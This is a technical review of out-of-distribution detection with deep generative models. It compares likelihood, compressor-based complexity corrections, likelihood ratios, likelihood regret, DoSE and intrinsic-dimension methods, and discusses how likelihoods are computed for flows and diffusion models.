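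Others had already suspected that the model was at fault. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the real data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and generic image transformations, which would apply to house numbers as well as animals. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that one can train PixelCNN++ to give specific OOD images low probability while keeping the in-distribution likelihood high. So the same class of models contains a better solution that ordinary training doesn't find.

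*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalised the typical-set test, found that it worked well with the same kinds of model, and concluded that the failure of likelihood is not clear evidence of a bad model. But the test's success does not settle whether the model is bad, because any test that flags unusually high likelihoods would also work with a model that wrongly assigns them to OOD images.

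The disagreement is largely about the assumption that the supports are disjoint, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath admit is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. This is correct but helps the typical-set account less than it seems to. Suppose that every image the true distribution could produce differs from a given house number by at least 20 brightness levels per value (root mean square), and add noise with a standard deviation of one level. The house number now has a positive density, but its negative log-likelihood is nearly 290 bits per dimension, compared with a few bits for an ordinary photograph, so plain likelihood would detect it easily. Let $p$ be the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs and $q$ the distribution of house numbers. House numbers have a lower average log-likelihood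 under $p$ than the photographs do if $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is larger than the entropy gap $H(p) - H(q)$, and it seems likely that it is.

On that reading, the two accounts are compatible. The entropy identity also holds when a trained model $p_\theta$ replaces $p$. Simple data have lower entropy, which raises their expected log-likelihood, and the trained model's error is that $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\theta)$ is too small to outweigh this advantage.

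The two explanations differ in what they predict for better models. If the true distribution really gives simple OOD data a high density, even a perfect model would fail, and only a different score can help. If the cause is estimation error, a perfect model would succeed, but the improvement needed would barely change the usual measures of progress, as the example with a million inputs shows. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect plain likelihood to start working just because models reach lower bits per dimension.

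For the ratio, replacing $p$ with a trained model turns the earlier condition into

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|p_\theta) > \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_0) - \mathrm{KL}(p\|p_0)$$

For the ratio to work, the in-distribution model has to fit in-distribution data better than OOD data, each measured against the best possible fit, by a wider margin than the background model does. If both models give smooth images too much probability, dividing cancels the shared error. Bits per dimension on held-out data reflect only one of the four terms, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|p_\theta)$, so a better score is not enough to predict how the ratio will behave.

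## Can one complexity estimate do the job of the second model?

A compressor takes the least compute of any available background model, but it corrects the likelihood only if it saves roughly the right number of bits on simple images. How close it gets to that number depends on which regularities it can encode.

### What a compressed file measures

File size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs $x$, though rarely the shortest one. If the file has $|C(x)|$ bits and the decompressor $c$ bits, then

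$$K(x) \le |C(x)| + c$$

The bound can be very loose. A program of a few lines can reproduce an image filled with the binary digits of π, but an image compressor stores it at nearly full size. No algorithm computes $K$, so there is no general way to check how loose the bound is. It may well be looser for some kinds of image than for others.

The three formats that Serrà and colleagues tried look for different patterns:

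- PNG predicts each value from its neighbours to the left, above and diagonally above, in the same colour channel. It then replaces repeated strings of prediction errors with pointers and gives common symbols shorter codes.
- JPEG2000, in its lossless mode, converts the colours to one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels. It then splits the image repeatedly into a coarse version and fine detail, and the detail takes few bits where the image is smooth.
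- FLIF also converts the colours and predicts from neighbours. In addition, it learns a small decision tree for each image, which estimates how large the next prediction error will be from the pixels around it.

All three mostly exploit the similarity of nearby pixels, and none has any notion of an object.

With the true $K$, the correction would come with a strong guarantee. One way to describe $x$ is to describe a distribution $q$ first and then encode $x$ with it, so $K(x)$ is at most $-\log_2 q(x) + K(q)$ plus a constant, for any $q$ that a program can compute. In total bits, this gives

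$$-\log_2 p(x) - K(x) \;\ge\; \log_2\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - K(q) - \text{constant}$$

The score would therefore fall short of the ideal log-ratio by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the OOD distribution. But that number is probably large compared with the number of bits needed to encode a small image. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) built a neural compressor whose smallest version is 0.49 MB, or about 4 million bits, and encodes a CIFAR-10 image in about 10,400 bits. Shorter descriptions of natural images surely exist, but one would have to fit in a few thousand bits for the guarantee to be useful for a single image of this size.

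Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the standard formats compress such images, which shows how far those formats are from ideal. The first two rows below are networks trained on CIFAR-10. The local model uses only nearby pixels.

| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN | 3.12 | 2.13 | 3.33 |
| Local model | 3.25 | 2.13 | 3.35 |
| FLIF | 4.19 | 2.93 | 4.44 |
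| JPEG2000 | 5.56 | 4.10 | 5.70 |
| PNG | 5.87 | 5.68 | 6.62 |

These averages contradict Serrà and colleagues' argument that a compressor should predict unfamiliar images better than a specialised model does. PixelCNN was not trained on house numbers, yet on average it needs 0.80 fewer bits per dimension to encode them than FLIF does. The complexity-corrected score with FLIF averages about −1.07 for CIFAR-10 and −0.80 for SVHN. SVHN correctly scores higher, but both averages are negative, so the natural threshold of zero would classify the typical house number as in-distribution. In practice the threshold has to be set from in-distribution scores.

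### The results in full

The correction's most prominent results came from house numbers and digits. Results on the harder image sets are more mixed. These are AUROCs from Serrà and colleagues for models trained on CIFAR-10, first with plain likelihood and then with each compressor.

| OOD images | Glow, plain | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF | PixelCNN++, plain | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
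| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.797 | 0.859 | 0.643 | 0.710 | 0.704 | 0.760 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.657 | 0.735 | 0.589 |
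| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |

The last two rows, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, are the weak cases. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in the same style as CIFAR-10 but with a hundred other classes, and TinyImageNet has two hundred classes of everyday things. Correcting PixelCNN++ with FLIF raises the AUROC for CIFAR-100 only from 0.526 to 0.535 and lowers it for TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589. The paper calls the TinyImageNet result the only case in which the correction hurts, but its own figures show that JPEG2000 also lowers the PixelCNN++ result on CIFAR-100, to 0.514. Both sets share some animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely OOD, as the paper notes.

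Glow seems to do better on CIFAR-100, at 0.736 with FLIF, but part of this probably has nothing to do with the new classes. The experiment compares OOD images with the model's training images, which a trained model usually fits slightly better than fresh images of the same kind. When the team scored CIFAR-10's own test images as if they were OOD, Glow's AUROC was 0.564 with plain likelihood and 0.618 after the correction; the ideal is 0.5. For PixelCNN++ the corrected figure was 0.514, so by this score CIFAR-100 (0.535) is hardly more unfamiliar than new CIFAR-10 images.

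Even so, a compressor can outperform a trained background model when the generative model is not autoregressive. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applied both corrections to one normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction scored 0.835 on SVHN, while the ratio with a background model trained on corrupted images scored 0.299. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reported 0.912 with PNG compression and 0.265 with the trained background model, both on a VAE. The 2019 result of about 0.93 for that ratio came from PixelCNN++, which is autoregressive, and the method doesn't seem to carry over easily to models that aren't.

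Kamkari and colleagues also tested the reverse case, which Serrà and colleagues had left out, where a flow is trained on simple images and has to detect complex ones. Plain likelihood already works well here, and the correction makes detection worse. With SVHN as the training data, plain likelihood scored 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.996 on CelebA, while the complexity-corrected version scored 0.771 and 0.639. This happens because complex images have large files, and subtracting a large file size makes them look more familiar. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, saw a similar loss when they applied a PNG correction to a flow-matching model. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the 2019 corrections overfit to the cases in which plain likelihood fails. Users can't tell in advance whether to apply the correction unless they know whether future OOD inputs will be simpler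 or more complex than the training data.

### Do better compressors and larger models help?

Serrà and colleagues conjectured that both would make the score more reliable. If so, FLIF, the strongest of the three compressors, should usually give the best result. In the table of AUROCs above, it does so in four of the twelve comparisons, JPEG2000 in six and PNG in two. JPEG2000 has a higher AUROC than FLIF on SVHN, although its files are about a third larger.

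The bits-per-dimension figures suggest why. A compressor helps with SVHN if the drop in its bits per dimension from CIFAR-10 to SVHN is larger than the trained model's. PixelCNN needs 0.99 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. JPEG2000 needs 1.46 fewer and FLIF 1.26 fewer, so JPEG2000 leaves the wider margin. PNG needs only 0.19 fewer in these measurements, which should leave the ranking reversed. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues report. The two teams presumably used different encoder settings or prepared the images differently, so "PNG size" is not a fully specified method.

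JPEG2000 works poorly for detecting handwritten digits when the model was trained on clothing images. Its AUROC was 0.493 with Glow and 0.687 with PixelCNN++, and Xiao and colleagues got 0.553 with a VAE. PNG scored between 0.82 and 0.95 on the same three models. The reason is probably that JPEG2000 separates an image into a smooth version and fine detail, which suits thin, sharp strokes on a black background badly and makes its files for digits too large to correct the likelihood. Serrà and colleagues also tried using the smallest file from any compressor for each image, but this changed little because FLIF's was nearly always the smallest.

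Model size also makes little difference once the apparent mix-up of compressors in the paper's size comparison is corrected. With PNG throughout, going from two blocks of layers to three raises the AUROC on all six image sets in the table by 0.01 to 0.06. Then doubling the layers in each block changes no AUROC by more than 0.005. Larger models may still help in other ways, but these experiments don't show a trend to extrapolate.

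There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture about compressors. The best available compressor for CIFAR-10 photographs would be the trained model itself, which is useless as a divisor. A useful compressor must encode the shared structure well without exploiting whatever makes the in-distribution data special, and overall file size doesn't measure whether it does both.

### What a file size leaves out

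Two images can have files of the same size and still differ in texture, layout or subject. Mirroring a photograph leaves its complexity unchanged by any sensible measure, and a photograph of a dog need not be simpler than one of a cat. For near-OOD data, there is therefore often no difference in complexity to correct. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments, compressed size alone separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.483 and from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 0.548, both close to chance.

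Subtracting complexity can still help a little in such cases, because it removes some of the variation within each data set. A busy photograph and a plain one from the same set get closer scores, which makes small differences between sets easier to see. But the trained model's likelihood must already contain the difference, so subtracting file size won't help if the model gives a new kind of animal the same number of bits as a familiar one.

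A single complexity estimate also has a fixed scale, which the trained model's likelihood may not share. On Xiao and colleagues' VAE trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood detected random noise perfectly. After subtracting the compressed file size, the AUROC was 0.032 with PNG and 0.054 with JPEG2000, almost completely reversed. They attribute this to the VAE compressing every image into a small code, which narrows the range of its likelihoods. By their measurements, the VAE's negative log-likelihood was 1.86 bits per dimension higher for noise than for CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN. (The VAE's absolute figure for noise, 5.98 bits, looks too low, since independent uniform 8-bit noise has an entropy of 8 bits per value.) The file size of noise is still large, so subtracting it overcorrects.

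### Text, audio and sequences

Images are unusual in having several good lossless compressors. For text, the obvious choice is a general-purpose compressor such as zlib, which uses the same algorithm as the last stage of PNG. It replaces strings that already appeared in the preceding 32 kilobytes with pointers. That works on long documents, but a sentence or a short prompt contains few repeats, so its compressed size mostly reflects its length. Zlib would detect repetitive text, which is also easy for language models to predict, but it has no information about grammar or common phrases beyond what the text itself contains.

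For audio, lossless formats such as FLAC predict each sample from the previous ones and store the error, much as PNG does with pixels. Complexity estimates based on them would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as those based on PNG, with silence and steady tones corresponding to constant-colour images.

A complexity estimate is more promising for DNA, where GC-content is a known cause of bias in the likelihood. A code that uses only a fragment's letter frequencies needs about 1.65 bits per letter at a GC-content of 16.5% and 2 bits at 50%, a difference of nearly 90 bits for a 250-letter fragment. Subtracting this code length would require no trained background model and would remove some of the GC bias that Ren and colleagues found, but not any bias from longer patterns.

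Other kinds of data, such as medical measurements or tables with mixed columns, have no standard compressor. Bomatter and colleagues call the choice of complexity estimate arbitrary in such domains. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, make a similar criticism of both 2019 corrections and add that these again depend on how the data is represented. Ren and colleagues corrupt an image by drawing new pixel values uniformly, and what counts as uniform depends on the colour scale. Compressors have the same problem, since storing an image as hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue changes its file size by an amount that need not match the change in density.

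Where no compressor exists, a cruder statistic may be good enough for some purposes. Dauncey and colleagues used total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, to explain why digits get such high likelihoods. All MNIST images lie in a set of low-variation images that fills about $10^{-116}$ of the image space. A model that spread $10^{-10}$ of its probability evenly over that set would give each image in it $10^{106}$ times the density of a uniform distribution over the whole space. They did not use total variation as a detector, and anyone who did would have to choose how strongly to weight it, because it has no scale in bits.

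### Dividing by a model of local features

One way to fit a compressor to the data is to train one that uses only nearby pixels. Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that low-level features, such as edges and smooth patches, are common to all images and dominate the likelihood. They built an autoregressive network that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within a horizon of $h$ rows and columns. The first layer takes this neighbourhood as input, and all later layers process each position separately, so pixels further away cannot affect the prediction.

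With $h = 3$, the local model fits the data it was trained on, CIFAR-10, less well than a full PixelCNN does (3.25 bits per dimension against 3.12). On unfamiliar images the two models are almost equal (2.13 for both on SVHN). What the full model learned beyond the neighbourhood therefore helps with CIFAR-10 but hardly at all with unfamiliar images. Similarly, with clothing images, widening the horizon from 2 to 5 improves the fit to Fashion-MNIST from 2.93 to 2.88 bits but worsens the fit to MNIST digits from 1.48 to 1.51.

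The score is the log-ratio of the full model to the local one, and a low value marks an input as OOD. The justification is a product of experts, in which the full model $p_f$ is proportional to a local model times a non-local one:

$$p_f(x) = \frac{p_l(x)\,p_{nl}(x)}{Z} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log p_{nl}(x) = \log p_f(x) - \log p_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

The constant $Z$ doesn't affect the ranking, so nobody has to compute it. A valid image needs both plausible texture and plausible layout, and the ratio keeps only the layout. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, it rounded to 1.000. The paper's comparison overstates its method's lead on CelebA because it lists Serrà and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results in that column. The correct CelebA figure for Glow with FLIF is 0.863, not 0.736.

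The local model separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 at least as well as FLIF does, even though its average margin between them is only 0.13 bits per dimension, about half of FLIF's 0.27. Its scores must therefore vary much less from image to image, and this, rather than its average file size, is probably why it works better. This makes sense because both networks have the same training data and a similar design, so they tend to do poorly on the same images, and those errors cancel.

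Instead of assuming that an off-the-shelf compressor is neutral between kinds of image, the method assumes that OOD data share their local features with the training data and differ in larger structure. This seems to hold for house numbers and faces. It would be a bad assumption for detecting a scratched surface or diseased tissue, where the anomaly is in the texture, which the ratio cancels out. The method also requires choosing a horizon for the local model, because with a wide enough horizon the local model becomes the full model and the score becomes constant. The team left out CIFAR-100 because it overlaps with CIFAR-10, so there is no near-OOD result to compare.

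### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues wanted a score for VAEs, on which the other corrections had done badly. A VAE has an encoder, which proposes a distribution over hidden codes for each input, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. Training maximises the ELBO, $\mathcal{L}$, a lower bound on the log-likelihood, averaged over the training set. Likelihood regret measures how much the bound improves if one tunes the code distribution to a single test input:

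$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\tau) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the trained decoder, which stays fixed, $\phi^*$ is the trained encoder, and $\tau$ is the mean and variance of the code distribution. The regret should be small for a familiar input, because the encoder's output should already be close to the best $\tau$, and larger for an unfamiliar input, where optimizing $\tau$ should help more.

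Regret raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.193 to 0.875, slightly below the PNG correction's 0.912. Its advantage is that none of its scores were very low. It reached 0.994 on noise, where the PNG correction scored 0.032, and 0.974 on constant-colour images. Its scores were lower on faces (0.714) and on LSUN, a set of scene photographs (0.691), but the PNG correction did worse on both. Regret takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as the likelihood estimate.

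The paper describes regret as a log-ratio of two likelihoods, but it differs in kind from the other ratios. The true likelihood of an input under a VAE depends only on the decoder. Optimising the code distribution only tightens the bound on that likelihood, so regret measures how much worse the encoder's code distribution is than the optimised one for that input. Regret needs no background model or compressor, but instead assumes that the encoder fails on unfamiliar inputs in a way that a few optimisation steps can correct.

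That makes it hard to transfer. Glow and PixelCNN compute the likelihood exactly, so they have no such gap. Tuning the whole network to the test input instead would let it fit anything. When the team optimised the decoder as well, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195, because the fit improved alike for familiar and unfamiliar images. The team thinks the idea could extend to other generative models if someone finds a suitable part to optimise.

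### Several statistics at once

A different response is to stop looking for the one right correction. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute several statistics from a trained model and ask whether each takes a value that is common among training inputs. For Glow, their method (DoSE) uses the log-likelihood and its two components, the latent term and the volume term. For a VAE it uses five statistics, including the reconstruction error and the ELBO's penalty on the hidden code. A kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram, gives the density $\hat g_j$ of each statistic $T_j$ over the training data, and the score is

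$$\sum_j \log \hat g_j\big(T_j(x)\big)$$

with low values marking OOD inputs. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent. For Glow they clearly aren't, because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. A second version avoids the assumption by fitting a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training inputs in the joint space of statistics.

DoSE's gain over a typicality test, which uses only the total likelihood, is clearest with Glow trained on faces. The typicality test had an AUROC of 0.634 on CIFAR-10 images because their total likelihoods overlapped with those of the faces. The latent and volume terms differed between the two datasets, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancelled in the sum. DoSE uses the terms separately and reached 0.861 with density estimates and 0.949 with the support vector machine. With CIFAR-10 as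 training data, the density version scored 0.973 on SVHN.

DoSE thus assumes that OOD inputs will look unusual in at least one of the chosen statistics, rather than that one can identify the disturbance and subtract it. It can't detect OOD inputs that look normal in all of them. Both versions scored only 0.57 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.5 on mirrored CIFAR-10 images.

In a more recent test, Bomatter and colleagues applied the density version to a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 and got only 0.802 for SVHN and 0.432 for CelebA, compared with Morningstar and colleagues' 0.973 and 0.976. Bomatter and colleagues also found that DoSE scores still followed PNG file size quite closely, and that the method flagged familiar images with plain backgrounds.

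The gap on CelebA may be due as much to how the images were prepared as to the model. With flow models trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood has an AUROC for CelebA of 0.914 in Morningstar et al., 0.621 in Serrà et al. and 0.391 in Kamkari et al. Bomatter et al. cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they instead shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size. Comparing CelebA results across papers therefore means almost nothing unless the images were prepared the same way.

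### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues estimate an image's complexity from the generative model itself. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a point is the number of independent directions one can move in without leaving that region. A circle drawn on paper has an LID of 1 at every point. Simple images should have a lower LID than complex ones because there are fewer ways to vary them.

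A small LID explains how a model can give an input high density but almost never generate it. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99% of its probability on a thin disc, about 1 wide in two directions and 0.001 in the third, and the remaining 1% on a thin rod, about 1 long and 0.001 wide in the other two directions. The rod has about a thousandth of the disc's volume, so the density at its centre is about ten times as high, although only one sample in a hundred comes from it. Images of house numbers may be like the rod, but with far less probability.

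The detector uses two thresholds, flagging an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. For a normalizing flow, the LID estimate comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the map from latent space to image. Its singular values measure how far the map stretches each direction, and the estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times, uses the network each time to estimate the direction back toward the data, and counts the independent directions among these estimates. Moving along these directions leaves the thin region, so subtracting their number from the number of pixel values gives the LID. Running a simpler estimator on the training data gives the cutoff, so the method needs no OOD examples.

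On the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was 0.936 for SVHN, against 0.835 for the complexity correction, and 0.655 for CelebA, against 0.479. It scored lower than the correction in one of eight comparisons, on handwritten characters with a flow trained on clothing images (0.864 against 0.935). With a diffusion model, its AUROC was 0.944 for SVHN and 0.648 for CelebA. When the training data were SVHN, it matched plain likelihood's AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.996.

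That last result is less impressive than it seems. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false alarm rate, and the reported AUROC uses the best pair for each OOD data set. The single-threshold methods in the comparison couldn't be tuned this way. A low enough LID threshold disables the LID test, so the method can't score below plain likelihood by this measure. A user without OOD data would have to fix both thresholds in advance and would probably get somewhat worse results.

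The method needs no external compressor, so there is no file format to choose. But it assumes that OOD data lie in a lower-dimensional region that doesn't overlap with the in-distribution one, and that the model's geometry is meaningful where it had no training data. The paper concedes that its diffusion estimator gives very different values from established estimators on image data. It argues that only the ranking matters for detection, which is plausible but leaves open what the estimate measures.

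The other drawback is the amount of computation. The diffusion estimator needs more network evaluations than the image has values, which means over 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and over 786,000 for a 512 × 512 colour image. Kamkari and colleagues expect the approach to extend to diffusion models that work on a compressed code. For a code of 4 × 64 × 64 values, the count would drop to about 16,400. For flows, the estimate requires the full Jacobian. Computing it is manageable for Glow, but Bomatter and colleagues judge it computationally prohibitive for modern flow-matching models.

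## Which modern generative models give a usable likelihood?

Every version of the correction subtracts one log-likelihood from another, so it needs models that can give an input's log-likelihood with a reasonable amount of computation. PixelCNN++ and Glow compute it exactly in one pass through the network. Large language models do too, but the diffusion and flow-matching models that now dominate image generation don't.

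| Family | What one can compute | Kind of number | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | Probability of a token sequence | Exact | One pass |
| Normalizing flow | Density | Exact | One pass |
| Diffusion model, ELBO | Lower bound on the log-likelihood | Bound, usually estimated from random noise | Tens to thousands of passes |
| Diffusion or flow matching, differential equation | Density | Estimate with random and numerical error | 100 to 1,000 evaluations |
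| Diffusion language model | Lower bound on the log-probability | Bound, estimated from random masks | Many passes |

### Exact likelihoods from transformers and flows

An autoregressive transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sums their log-probabilities, as PixelCNN does with pixel values. It can score a finished text in one pass because the network can process all positions in parallel, whereas generating a text takes one pass per token. A likelihood ratio therefore takes two passes, one through each model.

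Normalizing flows had fallen far behind in image generation until Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, built one from transformers. Their model, TarFlow, cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block shifts and rescales every patch by amounts that depend only on earlier patches, and the order of the patches reverses from one block to the next. This makes the volume term a simple sum. If block $t$ divides value $i$ by $e^{\alpha_i^t}$, and $z$ is the final output, then

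$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \sum_{t}\sum_{i} \alpha_i^t$$

TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, compared with 3.81 for Glow and 3.31 for a flow-matching model.

TarFlow's good likelihood and its good images come from separately trained models. The model with the good likelihood was trained with uniform noise one brightness level wide, the standard way to turn 8-bit values into continuous ones. Models trained with this noise produced no sensible samples. The best samples came from models trained with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 6.4 brightness levels.

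The second kind of model gives the exact density of a noisy image, but Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that this leaves the density of clean images unavailable. Scoring a test image requires adding noise to it first, which changes what the likelihood measures. Noise of this size has an entropy of about 4.7 bits per value when measured in brightness levels, so even the simplest data set needs at least that many bits per value on average. The likelihood gap between smooth and busy images should therefore shrink, while the gap between their PNG sizes stays the same, so subtracting the PNG size would probably overcorrect. A ratio between two flows avoids this mismatch if both use the same noise level and score the same noisy image.

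Later flows reduce the problem. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a single TarFlow on a range of noise levels down to 0.01, or 1.3 brightness levels. They avoided lower levels because training becomes unstable there. Clean images lie close to a thin region of pixel space, and a model can raise its density near that region without limit. Ruscio and colleagues built invertible maps between pairs of noise levels, including one from pure noise to clean images. That map gives an exact density for a clean image without numerical integration. They report the best sample quality among flows of the same size on CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet.

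### Diffusion models: a bound from denoising errors

To train a diffusion model, one mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into an image at a randomly chosen level $t$ and has the network predict the noise from the result, $x_t$. The trained model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Its ELBO has one term for each step:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big) - \sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\Big]$$

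Here $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise and $p_\theta$ is the learned process that removes it. The first term measures how well the model recovers the image $x_0$ from its least noisy version. The second is close to zero, because the noisiest version is almost pure noise. Each term in the sum compares one learned denoising step with the ideal step, which uses knowledge of the original image. These steps are all Gaussian, so with fixed variances each term reduces, up to a constant, to a weighted squared error:

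$$w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and the noise schedule determines the weight $w_t$. With 1,000 noise levels, the full sum takes 1,000 passes. One can estimate it from fewer levels, which adds random error.

A lower bound is good enough for training, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the ratio. If $g$ is the gap between a model's log-likelihood and its ELBO, then

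$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)} = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_0(x) + g_\theta(x) - g_0(x)$$

If the gap between the true log-likelihood and its lower bound is 50 bits under the first model and 250 under the second, ignoring it changes the log-ratio by 200 bits. An error that is the same for every input leaves the ranking unchanged, but the error isn't guaranteed to be constant. Xiao and colleagues' likelihood regret worked on VAEs because the part of the gap caused by the encoder was larger for unfamiliar images. A diffusion model has no learned encoder to cause this error, but its gap can still vary from image to image.

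### Diffusion and flow matching: a density by integration

*Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) describes another way to get a likelihood from a diffusion model, which replaces the random denoising steps with a deterministic path. The path follows the probability-flow ordinary differential equation (ODE):

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v(x_t,t) = f(x_t,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,s_\theta(x_t,t)$$

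The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the process adds noise. The score $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the gradient of the log-density at noise level $t$, which is the noise prediction in a rescaled form. Starting from an image $x_0$ and following the equation up to time $T$ leads to a point $x_T$ in the noise distribution, where the density is a known Gaussian. The log-likelihood of the image is then

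$$\log p_0(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ measures how quickly nearby points spread apart, so the integral plays the same role as the volume term in a normalizing flow.

A flow-matching model learns $v$ directly. Training usually pairs an image with a random noise sample, picks a point on the straight line between them, and fits $v$ at that point to the direction of the line. The likelihood comes from the same integral.

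The divergence is the trace of the Jacobian $J$ of $v$, that is, the sum of its diagonal entries. Computing it exactly takes one product of $J$ with a vector for each input value, so 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, at every step of the integration. Each product costs about as much as a pass through the network. Hutchinson's estimator needs only one product, using a random vector $n$ whose entries are independently +1 or −1:

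$$\nabla\cdot v = \mathrm{Tr}(J) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[n^\top J\,n\big]$$

For example, if $J$ has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, its trace is 3. The vector (1, 1) gives an estimate of 4, and (1, −1) gives 2. Their average is correct, but each estimate is off by an amount that depends on the off-diagonal entries.

As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, an unbiased estimate of the trace gives an unbiased estimate of the log-likelihood. This assumes that the differential equation is solved exactly, and averaging over more random vectors doesn't remove the solver's error. *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) describes a typical setup, an adaptive solver with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. In *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, Ai, He and colleagues (2025) say that computing a likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations and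 that results with ten or fewer are vastly inaccurate.

Random error matters more for detection than for comparing models. A published figure in bits per dimension averages over a whole test set, where most of the error cancels, but a detector scores each image separately. An error of 0.01 bits per dimension is 31 bits on a CIFAR-10 image. That hardly matters for detecting house numbers, but it could hide a near-OOD difference. Using the same random vectors for both models in a ratio would probably cancel some of the error, particularly if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

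The ELBO and the ODE density also belong to different distributions. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) distinguishes the model defined by random denoising from the one defined by the ODE, although both use the same network. The two would agree if the learned score were exactly right, but it never is. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), a low denoising error does not guarantee a good ODE density either. A likelihood ratio should therefore use the ELBO for both models or the ODE density for both.

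### Learned shortcuts

Two recent methods train a network to predict the divergence. In *StAD*, Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026) start from the quantity $-v\cdot s$, whose average over the data equals the average divergence. They then train a small additional network, without computing the Jacobian, to predict the difference between this quantity and the divergence at each input. They report faster and less noisy likelihoods than with Hutchinson's estimator. Few-step models learn to take long jumps along the path, and most can't compute likelihoods. Ai and colleagues add a second output to such a model that predicts the total divergence over each jump, which cuts the number of evaluations by about a factor of 100.

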